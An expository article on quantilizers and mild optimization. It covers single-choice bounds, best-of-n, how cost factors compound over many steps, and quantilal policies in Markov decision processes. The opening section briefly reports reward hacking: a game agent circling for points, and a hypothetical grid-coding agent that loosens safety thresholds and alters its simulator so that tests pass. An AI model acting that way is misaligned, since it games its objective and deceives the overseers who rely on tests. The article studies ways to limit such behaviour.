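# How mild optimization adds up over many steps: sequential and repeated quantilization

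## Quantilizers and the guarantee for a single choice

A quantilizer is a design for an artificial agent that picks at random among the better options a trusted source, such as a competent person, might have chosen, rather than always taking the option with the highest score. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed the design in 2015. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper*, describes such an agent as a compromise between a human and a maximizer of expected utility. The design guarantees that, on average, the agent does at most a fixed multiple of the harm the trusted source would do.

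Suppose a school wants its pupils to understand mathematics, and ranks teaching plans by the exam marks they would produce. Among the plans teachers normally use, those that produce higher marks mostly produce better understanding too. But the plan that would produce the highest marks is to get the exam paper in advance and have the pupils memorize the answers. A thorough search for the highest marks will find this plan every time, whereas someone who picks among ordinary good plans will seldom choose it.

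Software agents behave the same way. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners and maximized its score by circling endlessly over a single bonus, never finishing the race. That failure was harmless, but a more capable agent could do worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable maximizer of an imperfect objective brings about a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour stays safe. Its example is a coding agent that runs the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that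 acted at random would struggle even to get a code change accepted. Harm on that scale takes skilled search, which is why options should be drawn from a source that searches less hard.

### The definition and the bound

The *base distribution* is a trusted probability distribution over options. For example, it might weight the actions open to a person by how likely the person is to take them. The *proxy utility* is the imperfect score that the agent uses to rank options. A *q-quantilizer* is an agent that samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by proxy utility, where q is between 0 and 1.

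The agent goes down the ranking from the top until the options it has passed have a total probability of q under the base distribution. It then picks one of them at random, dividing each base probability by q so that their relative probabilities stay the same. If an option straddles the cut-off, only the part of its probability that fits within q counts. With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer limited to options the base distribution could have produced.

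The table below applies this to ten teaching plans with q = 0.2. The first three plans together make up 20% of what teachers would do, so the quantilizer chooses among those three. The last column shows best-of-5, a related method that keeps the highest-scoring of five random draws.

| Teaching plan, highest exam mark first | Base distribution | 0.2-quantilizer | Best-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the exam paper and rehearse the answers | 1% | 5% | 4.9% |
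| Drill past papers and nothing else | 7% | 35% | 29.2% |
| Practice tests with feedback | 12% | 60% | 33.1% |
| Extra revision lessons | 15% | 0% | 21.2% |
| Tutoring in small groups | 15% | 0% | 8.5% |
| Weekly homework | 15% | 0% | 2.6% |
| Next chapter of the textbook | 12% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Group projects | 10% | 0% | under 0.1% |
| Educational films | 8% | 0% | under 0.1% |
| No preparation | 5% | 0% | under 0.1% |

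Write P(a) for the probability of option a under the base distribution, Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) for a cost that is never negative and that nobody needs to know in advance. The guarantee then takes two lines:

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every option a, because the quantilizer divides by q and sometimes leaves part of an option out.

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P(a)·c(a), from multiplying the first line by c(a) and adding up over all options.

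So no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely, and the expected damage from any source rises by at most the same factor. Suppose that stealing the exam paper does 1,000 units of damage and the other plans do none. The expected damage is then 10 units under the base distribution and 50 under the quantilizer, five times as much. A maximizer always steals the paper and does 1,000 units of damage. The factor of five is a worst case. If the damage came instead from skipping preparation altogether, the quantilizer would never cause it.

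Taylor also proved that, among all agents that give no option more than 1/q times its base probability, the quantilizer achieves the highest expected proxy utility. This is because it raises the probability of the best options to that limit before it puts any probability on a worse one.

The restriction to non-negative costs matters because a quantilizer can lose benefits that offset harm under the base distribution. Suppose group projects have a benefit of 100 units that the exam does not measure. Under the base distribution, this benefit averages 10 units and exactly offsets the expected damage from stolen papers. The quantilizer drops group projects and makes theft five times as likely, so it loses 50 units on average, while the base distribution breaks even. MIRI's announcement also mentions this weakness, saying that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high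 or very low expected utility.

Carey makes the condition precise by splitting the true value of an action into the proxy utility and a hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive, and lowers the average value of actions drawn from the base distribution by at most k, then a q-quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected proxy utility minus k/q. Halving q therefore doubles the possible hidden loss, so it improves the guarantee only if choosing from the better half of the options raises expected proxy utility by more than k/q. If the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee.

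Carey's experiments suggest that the practical gains are uneven. The three simulated tasks were driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on recordings of people playing, and they learned to imitate the recordings that scored best on a flawed proxy. In all three tasks, reinforcement-learning agents that maximized the proxy directly earned high proxy scores but did poorly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with a network that imitated all the recordings, however, a quantilizer did clearly better only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, even though pinball was the one task for which the theory gave a guarantee. The theorem limits losses for the exact distribution Q but does not guarantee an improvement on the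 base distribution, and a network trained on a few hundred recordings only approximates Q.

### Density ratio, cost factor and KL divergence

To compare quantilizers with other cautious agents, we need a common measure of how far an agent has moved from its base distribution. The *density ratio* of an option, Q(a)/P(a), is how many times likelier the option is under the agent than under the base distribution. The *cost factor* is the largest possible ratio of the agent's expected cost to the base distribution's, over all non-negative costs. It equals the largest density ratio, because no expected cost can grow by more than that ratio, by the same argument as above, and a cost that falls entirely on the option with the largest ratio grows by exactly that much. In the example, the cost factor is 5 for the quantilizer and 100 for the maximizer, which raises the probability of its chosen option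 from 1% to 100%.

The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is an average where the cost factor is a maximum. It is the average, under the agent, of the logarithm of the density ratio:

KL = Σ Q(a) · ln( Q(a)/P(a) )

If we ignore ties and options that straddle the cut-off, every option a quantilizer might choose has the same density ratio, 1/q. The average logarithm is therefore ln(1/q), measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. This is about 1.6 nats for q = 0.2, 2.3 for q = 0.1 and 4.6 for q = 0.01.

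A bound on the cost factor also bounds the KL divergence, since the average log probability ratio cannot exceed the largest one. But a bound on the KL divergence does not bound the cost factor. Suppose an agent follows the base distribution 99% of the time and otherwise picks one particular option, which the base distribution would produce once in a million tries. Its KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, but its cost factor is about 10,000, because that option has become about 10,000 times likelier. If the option is disastrous, the agent still picks it at least 1% of the time, despite the small KL divergence. For a quantilizer, each measure determines the other, but this is not true of agents in general.

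### Best-of-n, a practical relative

An agent can seldom list every option with its probability, but it can usually draw samples. It can then approximate a quantilizer by drawing n options from the base distribution, ranking them by proxy utility and picking at random among the best k. An option a appears n·P(a) times on average among the draws, and each appearance has at most a 1/k chance of being picked, so the density ratio never exceeds n/k. Drawing 100 options and choosing among the best 20 therefore gives the same bound, 5, as a 0.2-quantilizer.

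With k = 1 this becomes *best-of-n*, which draws n samples from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Language model developers use it widely, with a learned reward model as the proxy. Its cost factor is at most n, a bound that also appears in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the exact probabilities. If no two options share a score, best-of-n returns option a with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, where F is the probability that a random draw scores no higher than a, and F⁻ is the probability that it scores lower. For the stolen exam paper and n = 5, this is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%.

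As the last column of the table shows, the quantilizer multiplies the probability of every option above its cut-off by five and excludes the rest, while best-of-5 shifts probability gradually towards higher-scoring options. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) gives an option's density ratio under best-of-n as approximately n·Fⁿ⁻¹ when each option is individually improbable. Only options near the top come close to the full factor of n, and a middling option becomes rarer, so the KL divergence of best-of-n is smaller than ln n.

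A larger n is still riskier. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applied best-of-n to GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. As n grew, the share of correct answers first rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores rose. The paper's theory links the decline to the density ratio. The reward model's squared error is non-negative, so best-of-n can multiply its average by up to n, and the typical error can grow with the square root of n.

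### A guarantee relative to the base distribution

All of these bounds compare the agent with its base distribution, and none establishes that the base distribution is safe. If the base distribution is dangerous, the quantilizer is still dangerous, and selection can increase the danger. If a person would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer of that person's behaviour causes one at most once in ten thousand. If the person would cause one once in fifty decisions, the bound is 200%, which rules out nothing.

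*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a common arrangement in which this happens. A language model produces N responses, a learned safety filter discards some, and the system returns the remaining response with the highest learned reward. If 1% of the model's responses are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe response, the system returns an unsafe one about 63% of the time with N = 100 and about 99% of the time with N = 500. Keeping the selection close to the filtered distribution puts a limit on this growth that does not depend on N, but it cannot remove the unsafe responses that the filter let through, since even an agent that sampled directly from the filtered distribution would return them as often as they occur in it.

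### From one choice to many

So far the agent has made one choice, but most agents make many. An *action* is a single decision, such as one move in a game, one trade or one word of a text. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in every situation that might arise. A *base policy* gives a base distribution over actions in each situation. A *trajectory* is the sequence of actions and observations in an episode. The *horizon*, T, is the number of decisions in a trajectory.

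The proof above holds whatever an "option" is. Carey applies it to tasks with many steps by treating a complete policy as one option, so the agent quantilizes once and then follows that policy for the whole episode. The results of Wachi and colleagues also extend to complete trajectories drawn independently of one another, but not to methods that select step by step. Yet selecting step by step is often the only practical way to act, since an agent can rarely write out and rank complete plans before it knows how the world will respond. Such an agent may apply a factor of 1/q at each of T decisions, and each selection changes the situation for the next. MIRI warned in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This raises the question of what happens to the factor 1/q over the whole trajectory when the agent chooses many times.

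## Two games in a row: quantilizing each move or the whole plan

Taylor worked out the smallest case in 2015. An agent plays two games. In each one it names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that many points. The base distribution makes all numbers equally likely, q is 1/8, and neither game affects the other.

The agent can quantilize in two ways. *Per-step quantilization* applies a quantilizer separately to each action. In each game, the agent picks at random from the best eighth of the numbers, which lies between 0.875 and 1. *Whole-trajectory quantilization* applies a quantilizer once, to complete plans. A plan here is a pair of numbers, and the agent picks at random from the best eighth of all pairs, ranked by their sum.

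Each pair can be drawn as a point in a square with sides of length 1, where the area of a region equals its base probability. Per-step quantilization allows only the pairs in a small square in the top-right corner, with sides of 1/8 and an area of 1/64. Whole-trajectory quantilization allows the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which form a triangle with two sides of length 1/2 and an area of ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8.

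Either way, the agent spreads its probability evenly over the region, so every pair in it has a density ratio of 1 divided by the region's area. With q at 1/8 in both cases, the cost factor is therefore 64 for per-step quantilization and 8 for whole-trajectory quantilization.

Suppose that a disaster happens only if both numbers are above 0.875. An agent that follows the base distribution causes it once in 64 tries. The whole-trajectory quantilizer causes it once in eight tries, because the small square fills an eighth of the triangle. The per-step quantilizer causes it every time. Only the combination of its two moves looks unusual, since the base distribution itself produces a number above 0.875 in one game out of eight.

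The per-step quantilizer averages 1.875 points in total, against 1.667 for the whole-trajectory quantilizer and 1 for the base distribution. But its guarantee is eight times weaker, so comparing the two quantilizers' scores is not yet fair.

### How the factor grows with the number of games

The probability of a sequence of independent moves is the product of the probabilities of the moves, so the density ratios multiply too. Over T games, per-step quantilization gives

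Q(a₁, …, a_T) / P(a₁, …, a_T) ≤ (1/q) × (1/q) × … × (1/q) = q^(−T)

If we again ignore ties and options that straddle the cut-off, every sequence of only selected moves reaches this limit, and the cost factor is exactly q^(−T).

This number grows fast even when each selection is mild. An agent with q = 0.9 discards only the worst tenth of its options at each step, but its cost factor is about 194 after 50 steps and about 37,600 after 100. Limiting the factor to C over T steps requires q = C^(−1/T). For a factor of 10 over 100 steps, q must be about 0.977, so the agent may discard only the worst 2.3% of its options at each step. Over 1,000 steps, it may discard only the worst 0.23%.

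The factor q^(−T) is a worst case. It applies when the cost comes from the combination of selected moves, like the disaster in the two games. If the whole cost comes from one particular move, the factor is still 1/q, no matter how many other moves the agent makes.

An agent can realistically cause harm through a combination of steps that are harmless on their own. MIRI argued that a quantilizer could avoid handing its work over to a maximizer because the base distribution would make that very improbable. A less careful design might delegate this way because a maximizer is so effective at getting results. MIRI's argument works if delegation is a single option. But an agent that acts step by step might rent a server one day, write a search routine the next and connect the two a week later. People often do each of these things, so limiting the density ratio of each step does little to prevent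 the whole sequence.

In *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, a 2023 LessWrong discussion, a commenter imagined an agent that always takes the action at the 99th percentile of what humans would do. A chain of 100 such actions is not a 99th-percentile policy. It soon leads to situations that human behaviour does not reach, where the quantilizer's guarantee no longer applies. The commenter was not sure that this is all bad, because an AI would have to do something humans are unlikely to do in order to cure cancer. Compounding adds ability as well as risk. A chess program that repeatedly steered towards the luckiest tenth of a player's own short continuations would probably play much better than the player, even though the player could have produced any single stretch of its game.

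Selecting step by step also requires little sampling. Suppose an agent has 100 games to play and can draw 800 random numbers. If it arranges them as eight complete sequences of 100 and plays the sequence with the highest total, it averages about 54.1 points, with a cost factor of at most 8. If it instead draws eight numbers for each game and plays the highest one each time, it averages about 88.9 points, but its cost factor is 8¹⁰⁰, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. An agent that compared complete sequences would have to draw at least 8¹⁰⁰ of them to depart that far from the base distribution. Drawing that many is infeasible, so the computation needed for sampling happens to limit whole-trajectory selection in a way that it doesn't limit per-step selection.

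### The same guarantee, different scores

A fair way to compare the two methods is to give them the same cost factor and see which scores higher. With two games and a factor of 8, whole-trajectory quantilization uses q = 1/8 as before and scores 1.667. Per-step quantilization has to use q = 1/√8, or about 0.354, in each game so that the two factors multiply to 8. It picks numbers between 0.646 and 1, which average 0.823, for a total of 1.646.

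Whole-trajectory quantilization could not have scored worse than per-step quantilization, because Taylor's optimality theorem still holds when the options are pairs, and it covers the per-step quantilizer at factor 8. The per-step quantilizer selects from a square, and the whole-trajectory quantilizer selects from a triangle of the same area. The per-step quantilizer loses points by including the pair (0.65, 0.65), which adds up to only 1.3, and leaving out (0.6, 1), which adds up to 1.6, because it rejects the 0.6 regardless of the score in the other game.

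The loss is slight with two games but grows large with more. The table below shows the average gain over the base distribution, with the cost factor held at 8.

| Number of games | Average base score | Share of numbers that per-step quantilization keeps in each game | Gain from per-step quantilization | Gain from whole-trajectory quantilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
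| 2 | 1 | 35.4% | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 5 | 81.2% | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 50 | 97.9% | 1.03 | 4.75 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 99.8% | 1.04 | 15.0 |

A per-step quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q of the numbers averages 1 − q/2, a gain of (1 − q)/2 per game. With q = 8^(−1/T), the total gain over T games is T × (1 − 8^(−1/T)) / 2. The whole-trajectory figures for ten or more games use the fact that the sum of many random numbers roughly follows a bell curve. Here its standard deviation is √(T/12), and the best eighth of a bell curve averages about 1.65 standard deviations above the middle, so the gain is about 0.475 × √T.

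The gain from whole-trajectory quantilization keeps growing with the square root of the number of games, while the gain from per-step quantilization never exceeds ln(8)/2, or about 1.04 points. Both methods keep one sequence in eight, but they keep different ones. With 100 games, whole-trajectory quantilization keeps the sequences with totals above about 53.3, while per-step quantilization keeps those with no number below 0.02. An average sequence contains only about two numbers that low, and replacing each with an ordinary number adds about half a point, for a total gain of about one point. This gain hardly changes with more games, because the per-step cut-off has to fall as the number of games rises. The totals vary more widely with more games, however, so selecting the highest ones gains more.

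An agent that must select step by step and still keep a strict overall guarantee therefore does little more than imitate its base policy. Designers who want it to do more than that have to accept a weaker guarantee or make assumptions about the costs.

### Re-planning after the first move

Choosing a complete plan helps only if the agent sticks to it. Suppose the agent picks a pair jointly with q = 1/8 and plays the first number. It then treats the remaining game as a new problem and quantilizes again with q = 1/8 instead of playing the second number.

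The cost factor is now the product of two density ratios, one for each number. For a first number x of at least 0.5, the joint plan allows second numbers from 1.5 − x to 1, a range of length x − 0.5, so the density ratio of the first number is 8 × (x − 0.5). This peaks at 4 when x = 1. If the agent kept to its plan after playing a 1, it would draw the second number from between 0.5 and 1, with a density ratio of 2, and the product would be 4 × 2 = 8. But the agent that re-plans draws from between 0.875 and 1, with a density ratio of 8, so the product is 4 × 8 = 32.

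The re-planning agent averages 0.833 points in the first game and 0.938 in the second, for a total of 1.771. That total is low for such a weak guarantee. At a cost factor of 32, an agent that quantilized pairs once with q = 1/32 and kept to its choice would average 1.833, and even quantilizing the two games separately, with q = 1/√32 in each, would average 1.823.

With three games, the factor is about 106 for an agent that re-plans after every move, compared with 512 for separate quantilization and 8 for keeping to the original plan. Re-planning compounds more slowly than separate quantilization because a single move matters less in a long plan than in a short one. But each round of re-planning still multiplies the factor by more than 1, and the product grows without limit as the number of games increases.

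The same difficulty arises with other decision criteria. Gilbert and Weng (2016), in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents that maximize a quantile of their results, such as the median, instead of the average. Unlike quantilizers, these agents look for the single best policy instead of choosing at random. But the last part of their best plan for the whole episode may not be the best plan for the time that remains. Such an agent can optimize again at every step and accept that its moves may not fit together. It can also choose a plan at the start and never deviate from it, which decision theorists call *resolute choice*. A compromise is to choose at the start a plan that will still look reasonably good at each later point. Gilbert and Weng adopt resolute choice because repeated optimization can lead to a worse result than an available alternative. The re-planning quantilizer also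 does worse than it could, with 1.771 points where 1.833 were available at the same cost factor.

An agent that resolutely follows a complete policy can still react to news without selecting again. It also doesn't have to fix its second number in advance. After playing 0.9, it can draw the second number at random from between 0.6 and 1, which gives every pair the same probability as before. The guarantee weakens only when the agent ranks its options again and discards the worst of them a second time.

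So in practice, an agent has to remember how much selection it has already done. If it restarts every morning with no record of the day before and quantilizes a new plan for the rest of the project, it is re-planning in the harmful sense, even if each plan covers months.

### When the costs add up

All the factors so far allow for any non-negative cost, including one that falls on a single sequence of moves. Taylor also considered a narrower class. An *additive cost* is a sum of separate costs for each step, with none arising from combinations of steps. For two games this means

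c(a₁, a₂) = c′(a₁) + c′(a₂)

where c′ is the cost of a single move. The guarantee for a single choice then applies to each game by itself:

E_Q[c] = E_Q[c′(a₁)] + E_Q[c′(a₂)] ≤ (1/q) · E_P[c′(a₁)] + (1/q) · E_P[c′(a₂)] = (1/q) · E_P[c]

Here E_Q is the average under the per-step quantilizer and E_P the average under the base distribution. The same derivation works for any number of games, so the factor stays at 1/q. For example, suppose every number above 0.875 does one unit of damage. In two games, the base distribution does 0.25 units on average and the per-step quantilizer does 2 units, which is eight times as much, not 64 times. The argument requires that the games don't affect each other. If one move changes the situation the agent faces in the next, an early choice can lead it into situations the base policy rarely reaches.

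Taylor called the requirement that the factor stay below 1/q for all such costs the *additive cost constraint*. How much quantilization can gain at a given factor depends heavily on whether designers can rely on this constraint. With 100 games and q = 1/8 in each, per-step quantilization gains 43.75 points over the base distribution, with a factor of 8 if costs are additive. If they are not, keeping the factor at 8 limits the gain to 1.03 points for per-step quantilization and 4.75 for whole-trajectory quantilization. If costs are additive, whole-trajectory quantilization looks overcautious. At q = 1/8 over 100 games, it raises the probability of any number in any single game by at most about 30%, so additive costs can also rise by at most about 30%.

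Some real-world harms are roughly additive. If a clerk's mistakes on separate insurance claims each harm a different customer, the total harm is the sum. Other harms are not additive, as when one dose of a medicine is harmless but ten doses on the same day are fatal. Similarly, a few facts that are harmless on their own may together identify an anonymous witness.

Taylor herself gives a deliberately extreme counterexample. An AI decides every minute whether to buy or sell one Google share, and the base distribution gives each option a probability of 50%. Another computer watches the trades and writes a 0 to a file for each purchase and a 1 for each sale. After a million trades, it runs the file as a program. If the AI sells in exactly the minutes that correspond to the 1s in a dangerous AI's source code, the computer runs that code and the result is a catastrophe.

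Each order in that sequence is twice as likely under the AI as under the base distribution, because its probability rises from 50% to 100%. If costs were additive, the AI would be at most twice as costly as random trading. But the complete sequence is 2^1,000,000 times as likely, and it causes all the harm. An agent can therefore satisfy the additive cost constraint and still cause a disaster that random trading would never have caused in the lifetime of the universe.

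As Taylor pointed out, the example counts against the assumption and not directly against per-step quantilization, because independent quantilization would not itself produce the program. An agent that ranks each order by its likely profit will buy when it expects the price to rise and sell when it expects a fall, so the bits in the file will follow the market. To spell out a program, the agent would have to choose each order for the bit it adds to the program. It might do so if it ranked orders by their consequences years later and the program was likely to make it rich, but then the value of each order would depend on all the others, and the games would no longer be independent.

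Taylor suspected that independent quantilization is usually not dangerous. She asked whether some constraint could permit it while ruling out the trader that writes a program. Such a constraint would be stricter than the additive one but looser than the original, which covers all non-negative costs.

The same arithmetic gives a partial answer. Suppose the total cost is a sum of non-negative parts, each of which depends on at most k of the moves. Under per-step quantilization in independent games, no combination of k moves becomes more than q^(−k) times as likely, so the expected cost grows by a factor of at most q^(−k), however many games there are. The additive case is k = 1, and the general case is k = T. If q = 0.9 and moves can do harm only in groups of three, the factor is at most about 1.37, even over a million games. In the trading example, k is the full million. However, somebody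 has to know k in advance, which the guarantee for a single choice did not require.

### Counting selection in bits

Factors such as 8¹⁰⁰ are easier to handle as logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed measuring optimization in bits. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability that a random choice would turn out at least as well as the actual result. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an agent that achieves the second-best of eight possible outcomes has p = 2/8, which gives 2 bits of optimization.

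A q-quantilizer always picks from the top fraction q, so by this measure its choice counts as at least log₂(1/q) bits, or 3 bits for q = 1/8. log₂(1/q) is also the KL divergence, in bits, of the quantilizer from its base distribution.

Up to a small constant, a q-quantilizer achieves as much as a perfect optimizer that may output only the same number of bits, log₂(1/q). One half of the argument uses a list of strategies that a fixed computer program draws from the base distribution. About one strategy in every 1/q belongs to the top fraction q, so a list with a few times 1/q entries almost certainly contains one. Specifying its position takes about log₂(1/q) bits, and identifying the list takes a few more. An optimizer with that many bits can therefore point to a strategy as good as those the quantilizer picks from.

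The other direction needs a base distribution that favours strategies with short descriptions. The best strategy an optimizer can describe in n bits then has a base probability of at least 2^(−n), up to a constant factor. A quantilizer whose q is no larger than that probability must pick this strategy or one that scores at least as well.

The equivalence covers the scores that the two agents achieve, not the harm they might do, but it has led to an objection to quantilizers. Researchers at MIRI had already considered controlling a powerful AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, and had mostly found the idea unsatisfactory. If a quantilizer is in effect an optimizer with a narrow output channel, the same doubts should apply to it. This objection leaves out the quantilizer's random draw, which limits its expected harm in a way that picking the best entry from a fixed, known list does not.

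The comparison with an output channel is still useful for an agent that acts repeatedly, because a narrow channel can carry a long message if it stays open long enough. Quantilizing T steps at q applies T × log₂(1/q) bits of selection in total. In the two games, quantilizing the whole trajectory uses 3 bits, quantilizing each step uses 6, and re-planning uses up to log₂(32) = 5. The mild agent with q = 0.9 uses only 0.15 bits per step, but about 7.6 bits over 50 steps.

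These totals measure how far the agent has moved from its base distribution, not how much it has achieved. In the comparison over 100 games with a cost factor of 8, both methods used 3 bits. Whole-trajectory quantilization reached an average total of 54.75, which the base distribution matches or beats 5% of the time. On Yudkowsky's measure, that is about 4.3 bits. Per-step quantilization reached an average of 51.03, which the base distribution matches or beats 36% of the time, or about 1.5 bits. The rest of its selection went into avoiding very low numbers in individual games, which had little effect on the total.

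Selection can thus add up to many bits without producing one strong plan if it serves a separate purpose at each step, which fits Taylor's intuition that independent quantilization is usually harmless. The danger grows when the rankings at different steps all favour the same distant result. At q = 0.9, a million decisions allow about 152,000 bits of selection. If every ranking favours the same result, that is enough to guarantee a sequence of actions that the base policy would produce with probability 2^-152,000.

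## Moving through states: quantilization in Markov decision processes

When the costs of separate moves add up and no move affects the next, per-step quantilization raises the expected cost by a factor of at most 1/q. In most tasks, however, each move changes the situation the agent faces at the next one. The usual model for such tasks is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

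### A corridor with a hazard

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10 from left to right. It starts in cell 0 and makes ten moves, each left or right. Moving left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. Cell 10 contains a hazard that does one unit of damage, and the agent can reach it only by moving right every time.

A base policy that flips a fair coin for every move reaches the hazard 1 time in 1,024. If the proxy utility rises with every cell to the right, a per-step quantilizer with q = 1/2 always moves right, because it keeps the better of two equally likely moves. It therefore reaches the hazard every time, and its expected cost is 1,024 times the base policy's.

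This cost is additive, so in independent games the factor would have been at most 2. The corridor differs because the agent's tenth position depends on all ten moves.

As in the independent games, the density ratios of t moves multiply to at most q^(−t). The environment's responses don't change this limit, because they have the same probabilities for both agents and cancel out. Adding up all the sequences that end in a given state shows that no state is more than q^(−t) times as likely after t moves. If c_t is the cost at step t, then

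E_Q[c_t] ≤ q^(−t) · E_P[c_t]

The guarantee therefore limits early harm well but late harm poorly. In the corridor, the bound is 2 after one move and 1,024 after ten, and the quantilizer reaches it exactly.

In some environments, the factor stays bounded. If someone put the agent back in cell 0 after every three moves, no position would depend on more than three coin flips, and the factor could never exceed 8. The bound also overstates the increase in risk if the base policy often reaches the hazard by itself. Suppose the agents keep moving for a very long time, and a move to the right in cell 10 leaves them there. The coin-flipping agent then spends about one eleventh of its time in each cell, and the quantilizer spends nearly all of its time in cell 10. The quantilizer's share of time in the hazard is therefore about 11 times the coin-flipping agent's, however large q^(−t) has become.

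Small changes in actions can lead to very different states. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained agents to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a proxy reward that put too much weight on the price of insulin. One agent stayed close to its base policy at each step and was only a little more likely to give slightly less insulin, but its patients' typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. The paper also proves that, in general, almost no limit on action probabilities alone can guarantee anything about the true reward.

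### Limiting the time spent in each state

If the harm comes from being in bad states, a designer can limit how much more time the agent spends in each state than the base policy does. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, developed this idea in 2018 under the name *quantilal* policy.

The *state occupancy* of a policy is the share of time it spends in each state, usually with less weight on later steps. Here d(s) is the agent's occupancy of state s, and b(s) is the base policy's. Kosoy sets up a game in which the agent chooses a policy and an adversary then chooses a non-negative penalty for each state. The agent knows only that the penalties would average at most 1 under the base policy. The agent's payoff is its expected reward minus η times its expected penalty, where the number η sets the penalty's weight.

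The adversary's best reply is to put the whole penalty on the state where the ratio d(s)/b(s) is largest. It can set the penalty there to 1/b(s), which costs the base policy exactly 1 and the agent d(s)/b(s). The agent therefore has to maximize

Σ d(s)·R(s) − η · max d(s)/b(s)

where R(s) is the proxy reward in state s and the maximum is over all states. For a single choice this is the trade-off that Carey described, with η in place of k and 1/q as the largest ratio, and the solution is an ordinary quantilizer. With many steps the solution has no such simple description, because the agent can't spend its time however it likes. To be in cell 7, it has to pass through cells 1 to 6.

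A designer can cap the largest ratio instead of choosing η, which is nearly equivalent. Suppose the reward in the corridor is the number of the final cell. The coin-flipping policy ends in cell 10 once in 1,024 tries, so a cap of 8 allows the agent to end there at most 8 times in 1,024. The best policy under this cap makes cells 5 to 10 eight times as likely as under coin flipping, puts the remaining probability on cell 4, and never ends further left. The agent can follow this policy by drawing a final cell at random with these probabilities and walking to it.

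| Cap on the ratio | Chance of ending at the hazard | Average final cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (coin flipping) | 1 in 1,024 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1 in 512 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 1 in 128 | 5.7 |
| 32 | 1 in 32 | 7.2 |
| 1,024 (always right) | certain | 10 |

In this example, the cap has the same effect as whole-trajectory quantilization with q = 1/8, but in general it is looser. If no sequence is more than eight times as likely as under the base policy, then no state can be either, but the reverse isn't true. For example, if the state in the 100 independent number games is the latest number, quantilizing every game at q = 1/8 makes no state more than eight times as likely, although some whole sequences become vastly more likely. So Kosoy's cap allows full per-step quantilization when moves don't affect each other, and becomes strict when they lead the agent to unusual states.

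### What Kosoy proved

An agent that follows a quantilal policy doesn't need to remember its past. Kosoy proved that one of the best policies is always *Markov*, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state and the time. Any policy that uses memory can be made Markov by averaging its action probabilities over all the histories that lead to a given state at a given time, weighted by how often each history occurs. The averaged policy spends the same time in every state as the original, so it earns the same reward and has the same ratios.

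If each step also counts for a fixed fraction of the one before it, the agent can ignore the step number too. One of the best policies is then *stationary*, meaning that it uses the same action probabilities whenever the agent is in a given state. The corridor does not meet this condition because it has a fixed length of ten moves.

A quantilizing policy usually has to be random, whereas an ordinary maximizer in a Markov decision process can always follow fixed rules. In the corridor, an agent with a fixed route ends in the same cell every time. Coin flipping ends most often in cell 0, but only 252 times in 1,024. An agent that always ended there would have a ratio of 4.1, so no fixed route can meet a cap of 2. With a cap of 8, the best fixed route ends in cell 2, slightly below the coin-flipping average, while the best random policy averages 5.7.

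Adding an imitation bonus to the reward is therefore a poor substitute. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) points out that agents that maximize a mixture of reward and similarity to the base distribution still tend to settle on one fixed action. If all the hidden harm falls on that action, the loss has no limit.

A quantilal policy also depends on the starting state, unlike an ordinary maximizer's best policy. This brings back the problem with re-planning. Suppose the agent in the corridor has a cap of 8 and is in cell 7 with three moves left. Coin flipping from there reaches the hazard one time in eight, so a new plan with a new cap of 8 would let the agent go straight to the hazard. The original plan lets it reach the hazard in only one of every 128 runs from the start. The agent therefore has to keep the policy it chose at the start, although it can forget its history.

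If the base policy is stationary, the reward the agent can guarantee (after subtracting η times the largest ratio) converges to a fixed value as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. A guarantee based on q^(−t) would become worthless over the same horizon.

Finding a quantilal policy takes a reasonable amount of computation. Kosoy showed that a computer can approximate one as closely as desired in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A follow-up, *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018), gives a method for finding one exactly. Both results assume that the weight given to later steps shrinks at a constant rate.

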